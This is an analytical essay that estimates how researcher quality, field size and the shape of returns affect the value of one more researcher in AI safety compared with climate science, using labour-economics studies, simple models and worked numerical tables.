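Going back to raw citations doesn't help. Every citation a paper receives is a reference in another paper, so in a field of constant size that cites only itself, the average paper eventually gets as many citations as the average paper has references. Raw averages therefore depend mostly on how long reference lists are and how fast the field is growing.

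Earnings are measured in the same unit everywhere, but they combine ability with the price that a field pays for it. In logarithms,

log earnings = log price of ability + log ability.

Differences in average salary between AI safety and climate science would mostly reflect who employs the researchers, rather than how able they are. If safety researchers at AI companies earn three times as much as climate researchers at universities, they could be three times as able, or the companies could be paying more for the same ability because they compete for people who could build commercial products. Some researchers also accept lower pay for work they consider important.

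Test scores from before people entered their fields avoid this problem. But they predict research output only weakly, so even large gaps in scores imply small gaps in output. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of research output, and σ is 0.64, the figure after removing luck and resources. A field whose researchers score one standard deviation higher on average would then be only exp(0.3 × 0.64) = 1.21 times as productive per person. Being twice as productive would require a gap of 3.6 standard deviations.

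People who move between fields are the most promising source, because they make field-normalised scores comparable. Suppose researchers who were average in climate science produce half the AI safety average after they move, while average AI safety researchers who move to climate science produce 0.8 times the climate average. Both groups lose something because part of their knowledge no longer applies. If the share they keep, c, is the same in both directions, then c/b = 0.5 and c × b = 0.8, so

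b = √(0.8/0.5) ≈ 1.26

and c is about 0.63. The average AI safety researcher in this example is 26% better than the average climate researcher, and a mover keeps 63% of her productivity. Using movers in only one direction would have confused the two effects. Unfortunately, people who change fields are unusual, and very few seem to have moved from AI safety to climate science. A more practical version would follow people who took the same physics or computer science degrees and then entered one field or the other.

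Expert judgement is the last resort. Few people know both fields well, and those who do have usually chosen to work in one of them, which may bias their comparison. Even within AI safety, researchers who independently scored the same proposals agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. A panel could probably recognise a large difference between two fields, but probably not a difference of 26%.

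### Dividing research spending by wages

No published study appears to have estimated b for AI safety and climate science. The two main large-scale attempts to adjust researcher numbers for quality compare the United States at different times, which raises the same problem of finding a common unit.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines whether each researcher still contributes as much to economic growth as in the past. It measures research input by dividing the country's spending on research and other intellectual property by the average income of men with at least four years of college. The result is the "effective number of researchers" that the spending could have hired. The reasoning is that less able researchers earn less, so they add less to spending and receive a lower weight without anyone having to assess them.

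By this measure, the effective number of researchers has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Productivity growth didn't rise with it, so research productivity (growth per effective researcher) fell by a factor of 41. It has fallen by a factor of 8 since the 1960s. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues (2020) kept this figure in the published version. Other ways of counting the whole industry's research gave factors from 8 to 26, while counting only Intel's research gave 347.

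The wage in the denominator should be the price of a fixed amount of ability, but an average wage also falls when the average worker gets worse. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, each with an ability of 1, and a unit of ability costs $100,000 a year. Spending is $10 million, and dividing it by the average wage gives 100 effective researchers. The field then grows to 200 people with an average ability of 0.75. Spending rises to $15 million and the average wage falls to $75,000, so the method gives 200 effective researchers, because dividing a group's total pay by its own average wage always gives the raw headcount. Dividing by the $100,000 price of a unit of ability gives the correct number, 150.

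Bloom and colleagues used the wages of all male graduates instead of researchers' own, which avoids the problem if graduates as a group stayed equally able. They acknowledged in a footnote that this is doubtful, because college attendance rose so much. (They conclude there that their method may overstate the rise in "research productivity", but they must mean research effort.) Redoing the calculations with national income per person instead of graduates' wages gave similar results. The broad decline in research productivity therefore seems robust, but this check doesn't distinguish a fall in researchers' ability from a fall in how much equally able people achieve.

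Some of the spending also goes to equipment. At a wage of $100,000, a $500 million climate satellite would count as 5,000 effective researchers, and a large computing bill would raise the AI safety total in the same way. Counting equipment this way is reasonable for measuring the total resources devoted to a problem, but not for judging how good the researchers working on it are.

### Inferring ability from earnings and job changes

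Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to measure the change in ability directly. They defined researchers as people in science, engineering and related occupations whose main activity was research or development. By this definition, the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold from 1960 to 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people were already in research in 1960, the newcomers must have lowered the average ability of researchers. This is a composition effect, a change in average quality caused by a change in who enters.

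In the model, people differ in a general ability that a college degree allows them to use, in ability at research, and in ability at other graduate jobs. They choose whether to go to college and then which kind of job to take. Two features of the earnings data make it possible to estimate how good the newcomers were.

Researchers' earnings became more unequal. When a profession admits only very able people, its members are fairly alike, and their earnings spread out as it admits less able people. Between 1960 and 2017, the variance of log earnings rose by 0.21 among researchers and by 0.24 among other graduates, while the share of workers with a degree rose from about 10% to 37%. The model uses the size of these increases in variance to estimate the gap between the people who would always have gone to college and those who joined them later.

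The other feature is how much people who change jobs earned before they moved. Those who leave research were probably close to choosing other work in the first place, so they resemble the last people to enter. In surveys from 2010 to 2015, researchers who left had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, and graduates who moved into research had earned about 18% more than those who remained in other jobs. In the model, this pattern appears only if the marginal researcher is less able than the average researcher and the marginal non-researcher is more able than the average non-researcher.

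Ekerdt and Wu estimated that average research ability fell by 48.9% from 1960 to 2017. A sixfold increase in researchers would then be only about a threefold increase in research ability. Nearly all of the decline comes from the expansion of college education. Researchers actually became a smaller share of graduates, which raised their average ability slightly. (The draft gives the annual decline as 0.86%, which is the total divided by 57 years. The compound rate is about 1.2%, and their growth calculations are consistent with that.)

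The July 2026 appendix to the revised version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), extends the period to 2021 and gives a decline of 52.6%. According to the new abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, adjusting for ability halves the fall in research productivity. This would reduce the eightfold fall since the 1960s to about fourfold.

They also argue that the wage adjustment by Bloom and colleagues fails for the reason shown in the example of the 200 researchers. In their data, the effective number of researchers grows about as much as the unadjusted number, as it would if the quality adjustment had mostly cancelled out.

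The weakest assumption is that selection caused the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates. Other causes could have contributed, such as employers paying more for the same differences in ability. Earnings also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less. The sensitivity figures in the appendix imply that if a tenth of the increase in inequality had another cause, the decline in ability would be about 45% instead of 52.6%. Sampling error is only a few percentage points, so most of the uncertainty is about the model.

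Some of the alternative explanations look unlikely. Inequality rose about as much among researchers aged 35 or under, which should not have happened if older researchers were simply benefiting from past successes while younger ones struggled. Adjusting earnings for sex, race and ethnicity hardly changed the result. Immigration could matter more, since allowing immigrants to differ from other Americans in ability reduced the estimated decline since 1970 from 37.6% to 31.7%. But that version implies that immigrants were 85% more able on average in 2021, which Ekerdt and Wu find implausible.

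Evidence that doesn't rely on earnings also suggests a decline in average researcher quality. Scientists and engineers in a survey cohort recruited in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a cohort recruited in 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. These scores can't establish the size of the decline, because the test measures general aptitude and the group includes engineers who do no research. In Denmark, an expansion of PhD places in 2002 coincided with a substantial drop in the average IQ of new PhD students.

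Patents show a decline too. Ekerdt and Wu compared American inventors in the first ten years after their first patent, counting the citations each patent received within ten years. Inventors who started in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Adjusting for technology type and number of co-inventors as well changed this only to 42%. But an inventor's starting year, experience and patent year can't all vary independently, so the comparison can't fully separate lower ability from less experience. If inventors now have more to learn before they become productive, as Jones argues, equally able newcomers would also look worse early in their careers.

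A halving therefore seems plausible, but the evidence that average ability fell is much stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. The estimate also covers a period in which American higher education changed enormously. Two fields that recruit from the same universities in the same decade would have to differ greatly in selectivity to have a gap that large.

### How much better AI safety researchers would have to be

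Since b is unknown, the table shows how large it would have to be for the two fields to have equal quality-adjusted headcounts. If seniority and working time are the same in both, this break-even value is the number of climate researchers divided by the number of AI safety researchers. The table uses the working count of 600 technical FTEs and the high value of 900. The last column gives the share of climate researchers who would be at least as good as the median AI safety researcher at break-even, assuming σ is 0.9 in both fields.

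| Climate count | Break-even with 600 in AI safety | Break-even with 900 | Climate researchers at least as good as the median in AI safety (600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC nominees (3,800) | 6.3 | 4.2 | 1 in 50 |
| Middle count, a fifth of their time (16,000 FTEs) | 27 | 18 | 1 in 7,600 |
| Middle count, half their time (40,000 FTEs) | 67 | 44 | 1 in 660,000 |
| Middle count, full time (80,000) | 133 | 89 | 1 in 37 million |
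| Broad count, full time (340,000) | 570 | 380 | 1 in a trillion |

From the third row down, the median AI safety researcher would have to be better than anyone you would expect to find in climate science. The lognormal curve is unreliable that far into the tail, but no reasonable curve would make this believable.

Selectivity could account for part of the gap. Suppose both fields recruit from the same million people, with AI safety taking the 600 who do best on some assessment and climate science the best 80,000. (This ignores the fact that they would compete for the same 600.) If the assessment has a correlation of ρ with log output, the average output of those selected, relative to the whole pool, is

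Φ(ρσ − z) ÷ p,

where p is the share selected and z is the cutoff in standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.64, the average AI safety researcher would be 1.7 times as good as the average climate researcher. A perfect assessment would raise this to 2.8. With a perfect assessment and a σ of 1.3, it would be 7.6. So the first row of the table is just within reach under extreme assumptions, although the IPCC nominees are a select group themselves, and a fair comparison would give them credit for that.

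The other adjustments are also modest. The middle climate count at half time gives a ratio of 67. If 25% of climate researchers and 10% of AI safety researchers are senior, as in the earlier example of seniority weights, the ratio rises to 91. If AI tools also double output per person in AI safety and raise it by 20% in climate science, the ratio falls to 55, and a b of 1.7 then reduces it to about 32. Together, these quality adjustments halve the ratio. If climate authors spend a fifth of their time on the subject instead of half, the ratio falls further to 13, a larger proportional reduction than all the quality adjustments combined.

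Quality could decide the comparison only if the raw counts were close. They are close if each field includes everyone who publishes on the subject, which gives about 80,000 climate authors and 70,000 AI safety authors. The break-even b is then 1.1, so a small difference in average quality, in either direction, would determine which field has the larger quality-adjusted headcount.

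## Estimating the value of the next researcher in a young and a mature field

The quality-adjusted headcount, Q, measures how much research a field already does. Someone deciding which field to join or fund needs to know how much one more researcher would add, which depends on the newcomer as well as on Q.

Under the logarithmic assumption, progress is k ln Q, and a newcomer with a quality weight of q adds

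k ln(Q + q) − k ln Q = k ln(1 + q/Q) ≈ kq/Q.

The approximation is accurate whenever she is a small part of the field. If Q is 600, it is less than 1% too high even for someone with a weight of 10.

Strong incumbents therefore make a given newcomer less valuable. But newcomers are often similar in quality to the people they join. If q equals the average weight in the field, q̄, quality cancels and the newcomer adds k/N, so only the headcount matters. The conversion factor b between AI safety and climate researchers, which nobody has estimated, also cancels. It affects how much research each field does, but not how much a representative newcomer adds.

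A newcomer of median ability is worth 0.67 times the mean when σ is 0.9 and about 0.3 times the mean when σ is 1.54. If σ is the same in both fields, this factor cancels as well. A newcomer who has no idea how good she will be should use the mean, because her small chance of being exceptional is part of her expected value, although the median better indicates what will probably happen.

The formula also assumes that hiring her adds a researcher to the field. If an employer has one vacancy and 33 applicants, hiring her means turning down the runner-up. The best of 33 applicants typically scores about 0.4 standard deviations above the second. If the assessment has a correlation of 0.5 with log output and σ is 0.64, she will produce about 14% more than the runner-up would have. Hiring her then adds only about 12% of her output to the field if the runner-up leaves the field, but nearly all of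 it if the runner-up finds another post there.

### The case for logarithmic returns

The best-known argument for logarithmic returns comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt. Suppose a field has ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 researcher-years each and ten that take 100. Researchers who start with the easiest solve the first ten problems in 10 researcher-years, the next ten in 100 more and the last ten in 1,000 more. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort therefore solves ten more problems. If the benefits of solving a problem are unrelated to its difficulty, progress rises with the logarithm of effort.

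This doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easiest. Cotton-Barratt also considers people who know both the difficulty and the benefit of every problem, and people who know neither and work on everything at once. Returns are roughly logarithmic over a middle range for the first group and diminish more slowly for the second. In one of his examples of the second case, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the marginal return by 1.4 instead of 2. He doubts that this matters much, because it happens only when researchers run out of problems, and real fields usually find new ones.

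The argument holds only if difficulties span several orders of magnitude and no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. The approximation is also least reliable at the beginning and end of a field. These limits are a concern for AI safety, which is young and may depend on a few large advances.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws on data about drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Data of this kind often fit more than one curve. For example, *Scientific stagnation* (Gwern) quotes a calculation by Jones that the number of American knowledge-producing workers grew about 19-fold during the twentieth century while income per person grew sixfold. If progress means percentage growth in income, this fits logarithmic returns, because steady growth took exponentially more workers. If progress means income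 itself, it rose with roughly the 0.6 power of the number of workers (ln 6 ÷ ln 19 = 0.61), so returns diminished much more slowly.

Carl Shulman, who has written widely on AI risk, has pointed out that people often mistakenly estimate the value of one more researcher by dividing the total good a field is likely to do by its number of researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, and each doubling of the field, starting from one person, added one percentage point. The average researcher accounts for 0.01 points, but one more adds only 1/(1,000 × ln 2), or 0.0014 points, about a seventh as much. A field of 500 would still have had a 9% chance. A newcomer adds less to a larger field partly because somebody else would soon have found much of what the newcomer finds.

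### Thresholds and other curves

A common alternative is isoelastic returns, in which marginal value is proportional to Q^(−η). Returns are logarithmic when η = 1. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that it used η = 0.375 to model donations through GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Open Philanthropy has also written that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

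With 80,000 climate researchers and 600 in AI safety, a newcomer to AI safety is worth 133 times as much as a newcomer to climate research under the logarithm, but 133^0.375, or 6.3, times as much with η = 0.375. Researcher quality cancels out under the logarithm but not with η = 0.375. In that case, if everyone in a field, newcomers included, were twice as good, each newcomer would add 2^0.625, or 1.5, times as much.

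Neither curve allows for a minimum useful effort. Raising the budget for distributing a vaccine worldwide from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing directly, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion could achieve a lot. Returns might rise at first in research too, if people need colleagues to check their work or tools that nobody has had time to build. One curve with this property is

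P = (k/2) ln(1 + (Q/T)²).

The next researcher's marginal value rises until Q reaches T, then falls and approaches k/Q. If T is 1,000 for both fields, a newcomer to AI safety adds 26% of what the plain logarithm implies, and the ratio of a newcomer's value in AI safety to that in the mature field falls from 133 to 35. If T is 5,000, the ratio falls to 1.9. Someone who thinks AI safety is too small to make progress would therefore reach nearly the same conclusion about the value of a newcomer as someone who thinks the field is already crowded.

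Expected returns can still be logarithmic when actual returns come all at once at a threshold. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* uses a model in which a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some amount D. Suppose nobody knows D, and it is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Each doubling of total effort in that range then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance that the problem has been solved.

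Cotton-Barratt recommends valuing extra work by comparing what would happen with it and without it. If researchers will eventually solve the problem anyway, one more researcher-year brings the solution forward by 1/Q years, where Q is the number of researchers in the field when it solves the problem. At the fields' current sizes, that is about 15 hours for AI safety, with 600 researchers, and seven minutes for climate science, with 80,000, which gives the ratio of 133 again without a logarithm. But if both fields need ten more years, and AI safety grows by 21% a year and climate science by 7%, they will have about 4,000 and 157,000 researchers by then, and the ratio falls to 39.

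Estimating the curve from data would be better, but *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for doing so, warns that poor data, wrong models and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make the estimates unreliable. Such estimates are hard even for whole economies with decades of records, and harder for AI safety, which has no agreed measure of progress.

The constant k may also differ between the fields. It combines the importance of a problem with its tractability, which is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort solves. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that a hundredfold difference in tractability is a very strong claim. Such a difference would usually mean that one problem is unusually easy to make progress on, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan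 for the other problem. Some critics of AI safety believe that nobody has a feasible plan for it, so they can infer very little from the headcount ratio about the relative value of the next researcher.

### Who joins next

Whether q/q̄ is close to 1 depends on who joins. One view is that the most able people came to AI safety early, when it offered little money or prestige and they had to see for themselves why it mattered. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who designed a widely used introductory course on AI safety, believes the field's best thinkers are still disproportionately people who were there near the beginning. The opposite view is that good salaries and prestige now attract able people who would once have ignored the field.

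The best evidence on what happens when research expands quickly comes from Denmark. From 2002, the government required universities to take more PhD students, and the annual intake rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400 in ten years. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, linked education records to patents and to the IQ test that Danish men take for military service. The average new PhD student's score fell from the 83rd to about the 77th percentile over the decade. The larger cohorts produced more patented inventions in total but fewer per person.

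If half of the later students would have enrolled anyway and still averaged the 83rd percentile, the other half must have averaged the 71st, about 0.4 standard deviations lower. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with log output, and log output has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.64, these additional students would be only about 7% less productive than those who would have enrolled anyway.

The growth model in the study implies a much larger gap. It assumes that talent follows a power law with a tail exponent of 2.2, which Akcigit and colleagues chose largely to match the spread of incomes among PhD graduates. With that exponent, doubling the number of places alone lowers average talent by 27%, and the additional students are 46% as talented as those who would have come anyway. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates of falling ability among American researchers imply an even larger gap when researchers'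 share of the workforce doubles. Both models infer talent from earnings, which also depend on luck and employers, so 46% is probably too low. The 7% gap is probably too small, because universities select on much more than IQ.

Growth doesn't have to lower quality, however. In the model of Akcigit and colleagues, spending a given budget on new PhD places alone lowers the average student from the 83rd percentile to the 78th. If the government spends the same money on research subsidies, the average rises to the 84th because research attracts able people who would otherwise have preferred other work. If it helps students with the cost of a PhD, the average rises to the 87th. They estimate that for every person with a PhD, there are two who have the talent and desire to do research but can't afford the training.

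Average quality falls when a field adds places faster than it attracts good applicants. AI safety has added many places since 2022, but some fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests that applications have kept up. That counts against a steep fall in quality, though many of those applications may come from the same people or from people with little chance of being accepted.

The claim that the most able researchers came early is also hard to test, because early researchers had advantages that later ones lack. They could choose the most obvious open questions, and they have had longer to become known. Working on an unpopular problem probably selected for independent judgement, but it is less clear that it selected for skill in running experiments, which much of the field now needs. The average incumbent's value seems a reasonable default estimate for a newcomer with several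 years' training, with 46% of that average as a low estimate.

### Effort already made and the age of a field

So far, Q has meant a field's effort in a single year. If progress depends on all the research ever done, a newcomer's contribution should be divided by that larger total. In a field that grows at a constant annual rate g, total past effort equals the current year's effort divided by ln(1 + g). AI safety, growing by 21% a year, has accumulated about 5 times its current annual effort, and climate science, growing by 7%, about 15 times. The ratio then rises from 133 to about 380. This probably overstates the difference, since old research becomes less useful. Much AI safety work becomes outdated especially fast because it concerns models that companies soon replace.

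Having little past work also has disadvantages. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the best time to work on a distant risk depends on the kind of work. People who start early can't see the problem clearly, so much of their direct research may turn out to be irrelevant. But they can change the field's direction, and the people they recruit have time to recruit others.

Suppose someone brings six additional people into a field of 600 this year, making it 1% larger. If the field grows by 21% a year and stays 1% larger than it would have been, the gain after ten years is 40 people. If money or supervisors limit the field's growth, the six mostly displace other people and the later gain is close to zero. Ord's argument for building a field early is therefore strongest before the field has as many newcomers as its senior people can supervise.

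In a mature field, newcomers may struggle to get noticed. Johan Chu and James Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that when a field publishes too many papers, readers lack the time to understand unfamiliar ideas and fall back on work they already know. In their data, the most cited papers in large fields keep their positions for longer, and new papers are less likely to join them. The few that succeed tend to rise quickly rather than gradually.

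ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging* reports how citations were distributed in electrical engineering as the field grew. When it published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations and the bottom half received 44%. At more than 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half received 20%.

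Fields usually get older as they get larger, so age could explain effects attributed to size. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans measured how closely the ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers matched the next year's. Publishing ten times as many papers raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. They also followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of papers when the field was ten times larger. This suggests that experienced researchers also change their habits as a field grows, so the pattern doesn't come only from newcomers who trained in a crowded field.

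Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out age as an explanation. The economist Joshua Graff Zivin, one of the researchers who studied the deaths of star scientists, said in Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) that it also isn't clear how to measure novelty or where one field ends and another begins.

A simulation in *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) gave the opposite result for turnover. The simulated scientists could each read 120 papers and cite 40. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, turnover among cited papers rose by 26%. Citations also became more unequal, and the correlation between a paper's citations and its quality fell from 0.95 to 0.74. If real fields behave like this, citation-based weights are less accurate in large fields even when new papers can still displace old ones.

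Some apparent changes in the pace of progress may only reflect growth in citations. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that papers now receive more citations in their first two years than they used to. Scientists may be noticing new work sooner, but a growing literature also provides more citations to every recent paper. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports a related objection to measures of disruption from Alexander Petersen and colleagues, who argue that more papers and more citations should lower the average disruption score over time even if science stays equally original. This objection weakens Chu and Evans's finding about disruption more than their finding about the ranking of leading papers.

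Even if they are right, field size explains only part of how hard it is to be noticed. Climate science publishes about 14,000 papers a year. If AI safety researchers published a tenth as many, the estimated difference in the year-to-year correlation would be only 0.09. AI safety papers also compete for attention with the rest of machine learning, so a newcomer to a small field can still face a crowded literature.

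### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It is a good test of what extra research achieves in a mature field because scientists have estimated the same quantity for decades. In 1979, the United States National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, then narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C.

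The range therefore halved in 42 years. If climate research grew by 7% a year throughout, its annual output rose about 17-fold, or by four doublings. That looks like steeply diminishing returns, but the range did not narrow a little with each doubling, as it would have on a logarithmic curve. It was as wide after 34 years as at the start, and then halved in the next eight.

Much of the late progress came from combining evidence. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues published an assessment that drew on the physics of feedbacks such as clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Each kind of evidence alone leaves a wide range, but the true value has to fit all three. Combining three independent, equally uncertain estimates reduces the uncertainty to 1/√3, or 58%, of that of a single estimate. Sherwood's team estimated a two-thirds probability that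 climate sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9°C.

Those 25 people share credit for the gain with the thousands of others who collected the satellite records, temperature series and measurements of ancient sediments they used. A researcher who joined in 1990 to study clouds might have had no visible effect on the official range for 30 years and still have supplied something the assessment needed. This makes it hard to measure a researcher's marginal value from a few years of progress, and AI safety has been a professional field for not much longer than that.

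Climate sensitivity is also only one of the questions that climate researchers study, so a newcomer might join a speciality of 800 people within a field of 80,000. If the field has 100 specialities of equal size and importance, hers has a hundredth of the people but also a hundredth of the field's k, so she adds k/80,000 whether we calculate her value for the speciality or for the whole field. She adds more by choosing a small speciality only if it has fewer people relative to its importance than the field as a whole.

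### Recruiting many people or a few

A field that wants more exceptional researchers can recruit widely and hope to get some, or it can search for them directly. Ngo favours searching directly. He thinks a small number of people make most of the progress on hard problems, and that people who need a softened message to become interested are seldom among them.

The table gives the typical output of the best of N people drawn at random from the same distribution, relative to the median person.

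| People recruited (N) | Best recruit, σ = 0.64 | Best recruit, σ = 0.9 | Best recruit, σ = 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 18 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 32 | 380 |

These figures are exp(σm), where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. When the number of recruits, N, grows from 100 to 1,000, m rises only from 2.51 to 3.24, so the best recruit's output roughly doubles if σ is 0.9. With a power-law tail, the best recruit's output grows as N^(1/α), so ten times as many recruits would raise it 3.2-fold if α is 2.

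Recruiting 1,000 people to get one star is therefore expensive unless the other 999 are useful too, which they usually are. When σ is 0.9, the best of the 1,000 produces only about 1.2% of the group's output, so broad recruitment works mainly by adding ordinary researchers. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers contribute almost nothing to the hardest problems, as Ngo seems to, should see little value in broad recruitment.

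The case for selection depends on how well anyone can identify good researchers. Suppose a programme assesses 1,000 candidates and hires the top ten, with a σ of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.5 between the assessment and log output. The ten will produce about 2.2 times as much per person as the average candidate. The programme will therefore get more research per dollar than one that hires at random, as long as assessing each candidate costs less than about 1.2% of the cost of employing a researcher, or $2,400 if that cost is $200,000.

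But the programme will probably miss the best candidate. The best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean in ability, but if ability and score have a correlation of 0.5, their expected score is only 1.6 above the mean, and the cutoff for the top ten is 2.3. They have about a one-in-five chance of being selected. Taking the top 100 would raise the chance to about two in three, as would taking only the top ten with a correlation of 0.8.

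If Ngo is right that a few people matter enormously, missing one of them is a large loss. This favours telling many people about the field, which takes few resources, and then being selective about jobs and supervision, which take more. The two policies conflict mainly if broad publicity drives away the best people or teaches newcomers a diluted version of the problem. Ngo and others worry about both, and there seems to be no good data on either.

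### Comparing one more researcher in AI safety and climate science

The starting case assumes 600 researchers in AI safety and 80,000 in climate science, logarithmic returns, the same k for both fields, and a newcomer in each who is as good as the average incumbent. With these assumptions, the formula gives the ratio of 133. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the two problems equally important.

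| Assumption changed | AI safety newcomer's value ÷ climate newcomer's value |
|---|---|
| None | 133 |
| Climate authors spend half their time on the subject | 67 |
| Climate authors spend a fifth of their time on it | 27 |
| AI safety has 900 researchers | 89 |
| Only the IPCC nominees count as climate researchers | 6.3 |
| Everyone who publishes on the subject counts, in both fields | 1.1 |
| The AI safety newcomer is of median ability (σ = 0.9) | 89 |
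| The AI safety newcomer is of median ability (σ = 1.54) | 41 |
| The AI safety newcomer is 46% as good as the average incumbent | 61 |
| AI safety incumbents are twice as good as climate incumbents, but the two newcomers are equal | 67 |
| Progress depends on all past effort | 380 |
| Each field solves its problem in ten years, and newcomers bring that forward | 39 |
| Returns are isoelastic, with η = 0.375 | 6.3 |
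| Returns rise until a field has 1,000 researchers | 35 |
| Returns rise until a field has 5,000 researchers | 1.9 |
| A doubling of effort achieves a tenth as much in AI safety | 13 |

Assumptions about quality change the ratio by at most a factor of about three. Better project choice could roughly double a newcomer's value in either field. The definition of the fields and the shape of the returns curve each change the ratio by a factor of 20 or more.

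The assumptions also interact. If climate authors spend half their time on the subject, returns are isoelastic with η = 0.375, and the AI safety newcomer is 46% as good as the average incumbent, the ratio is 0.46 × 67^0.375, or 2.2. All three assumptions are plausible, though the last two are unfavorable to AI safety. If climate authors spend half their time on the subject and progress depends on all past effort, the ratio is about 190.

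The ratio is how many times as productive a person would have to be in climate science as in the other field to do as much good there. Hardly anyone could be 190 times as productive in one field as in the other. But at a ratio of 2.2, a degree in atmospheric physics and an offer from a good climate group could easily make climate science the better choice.
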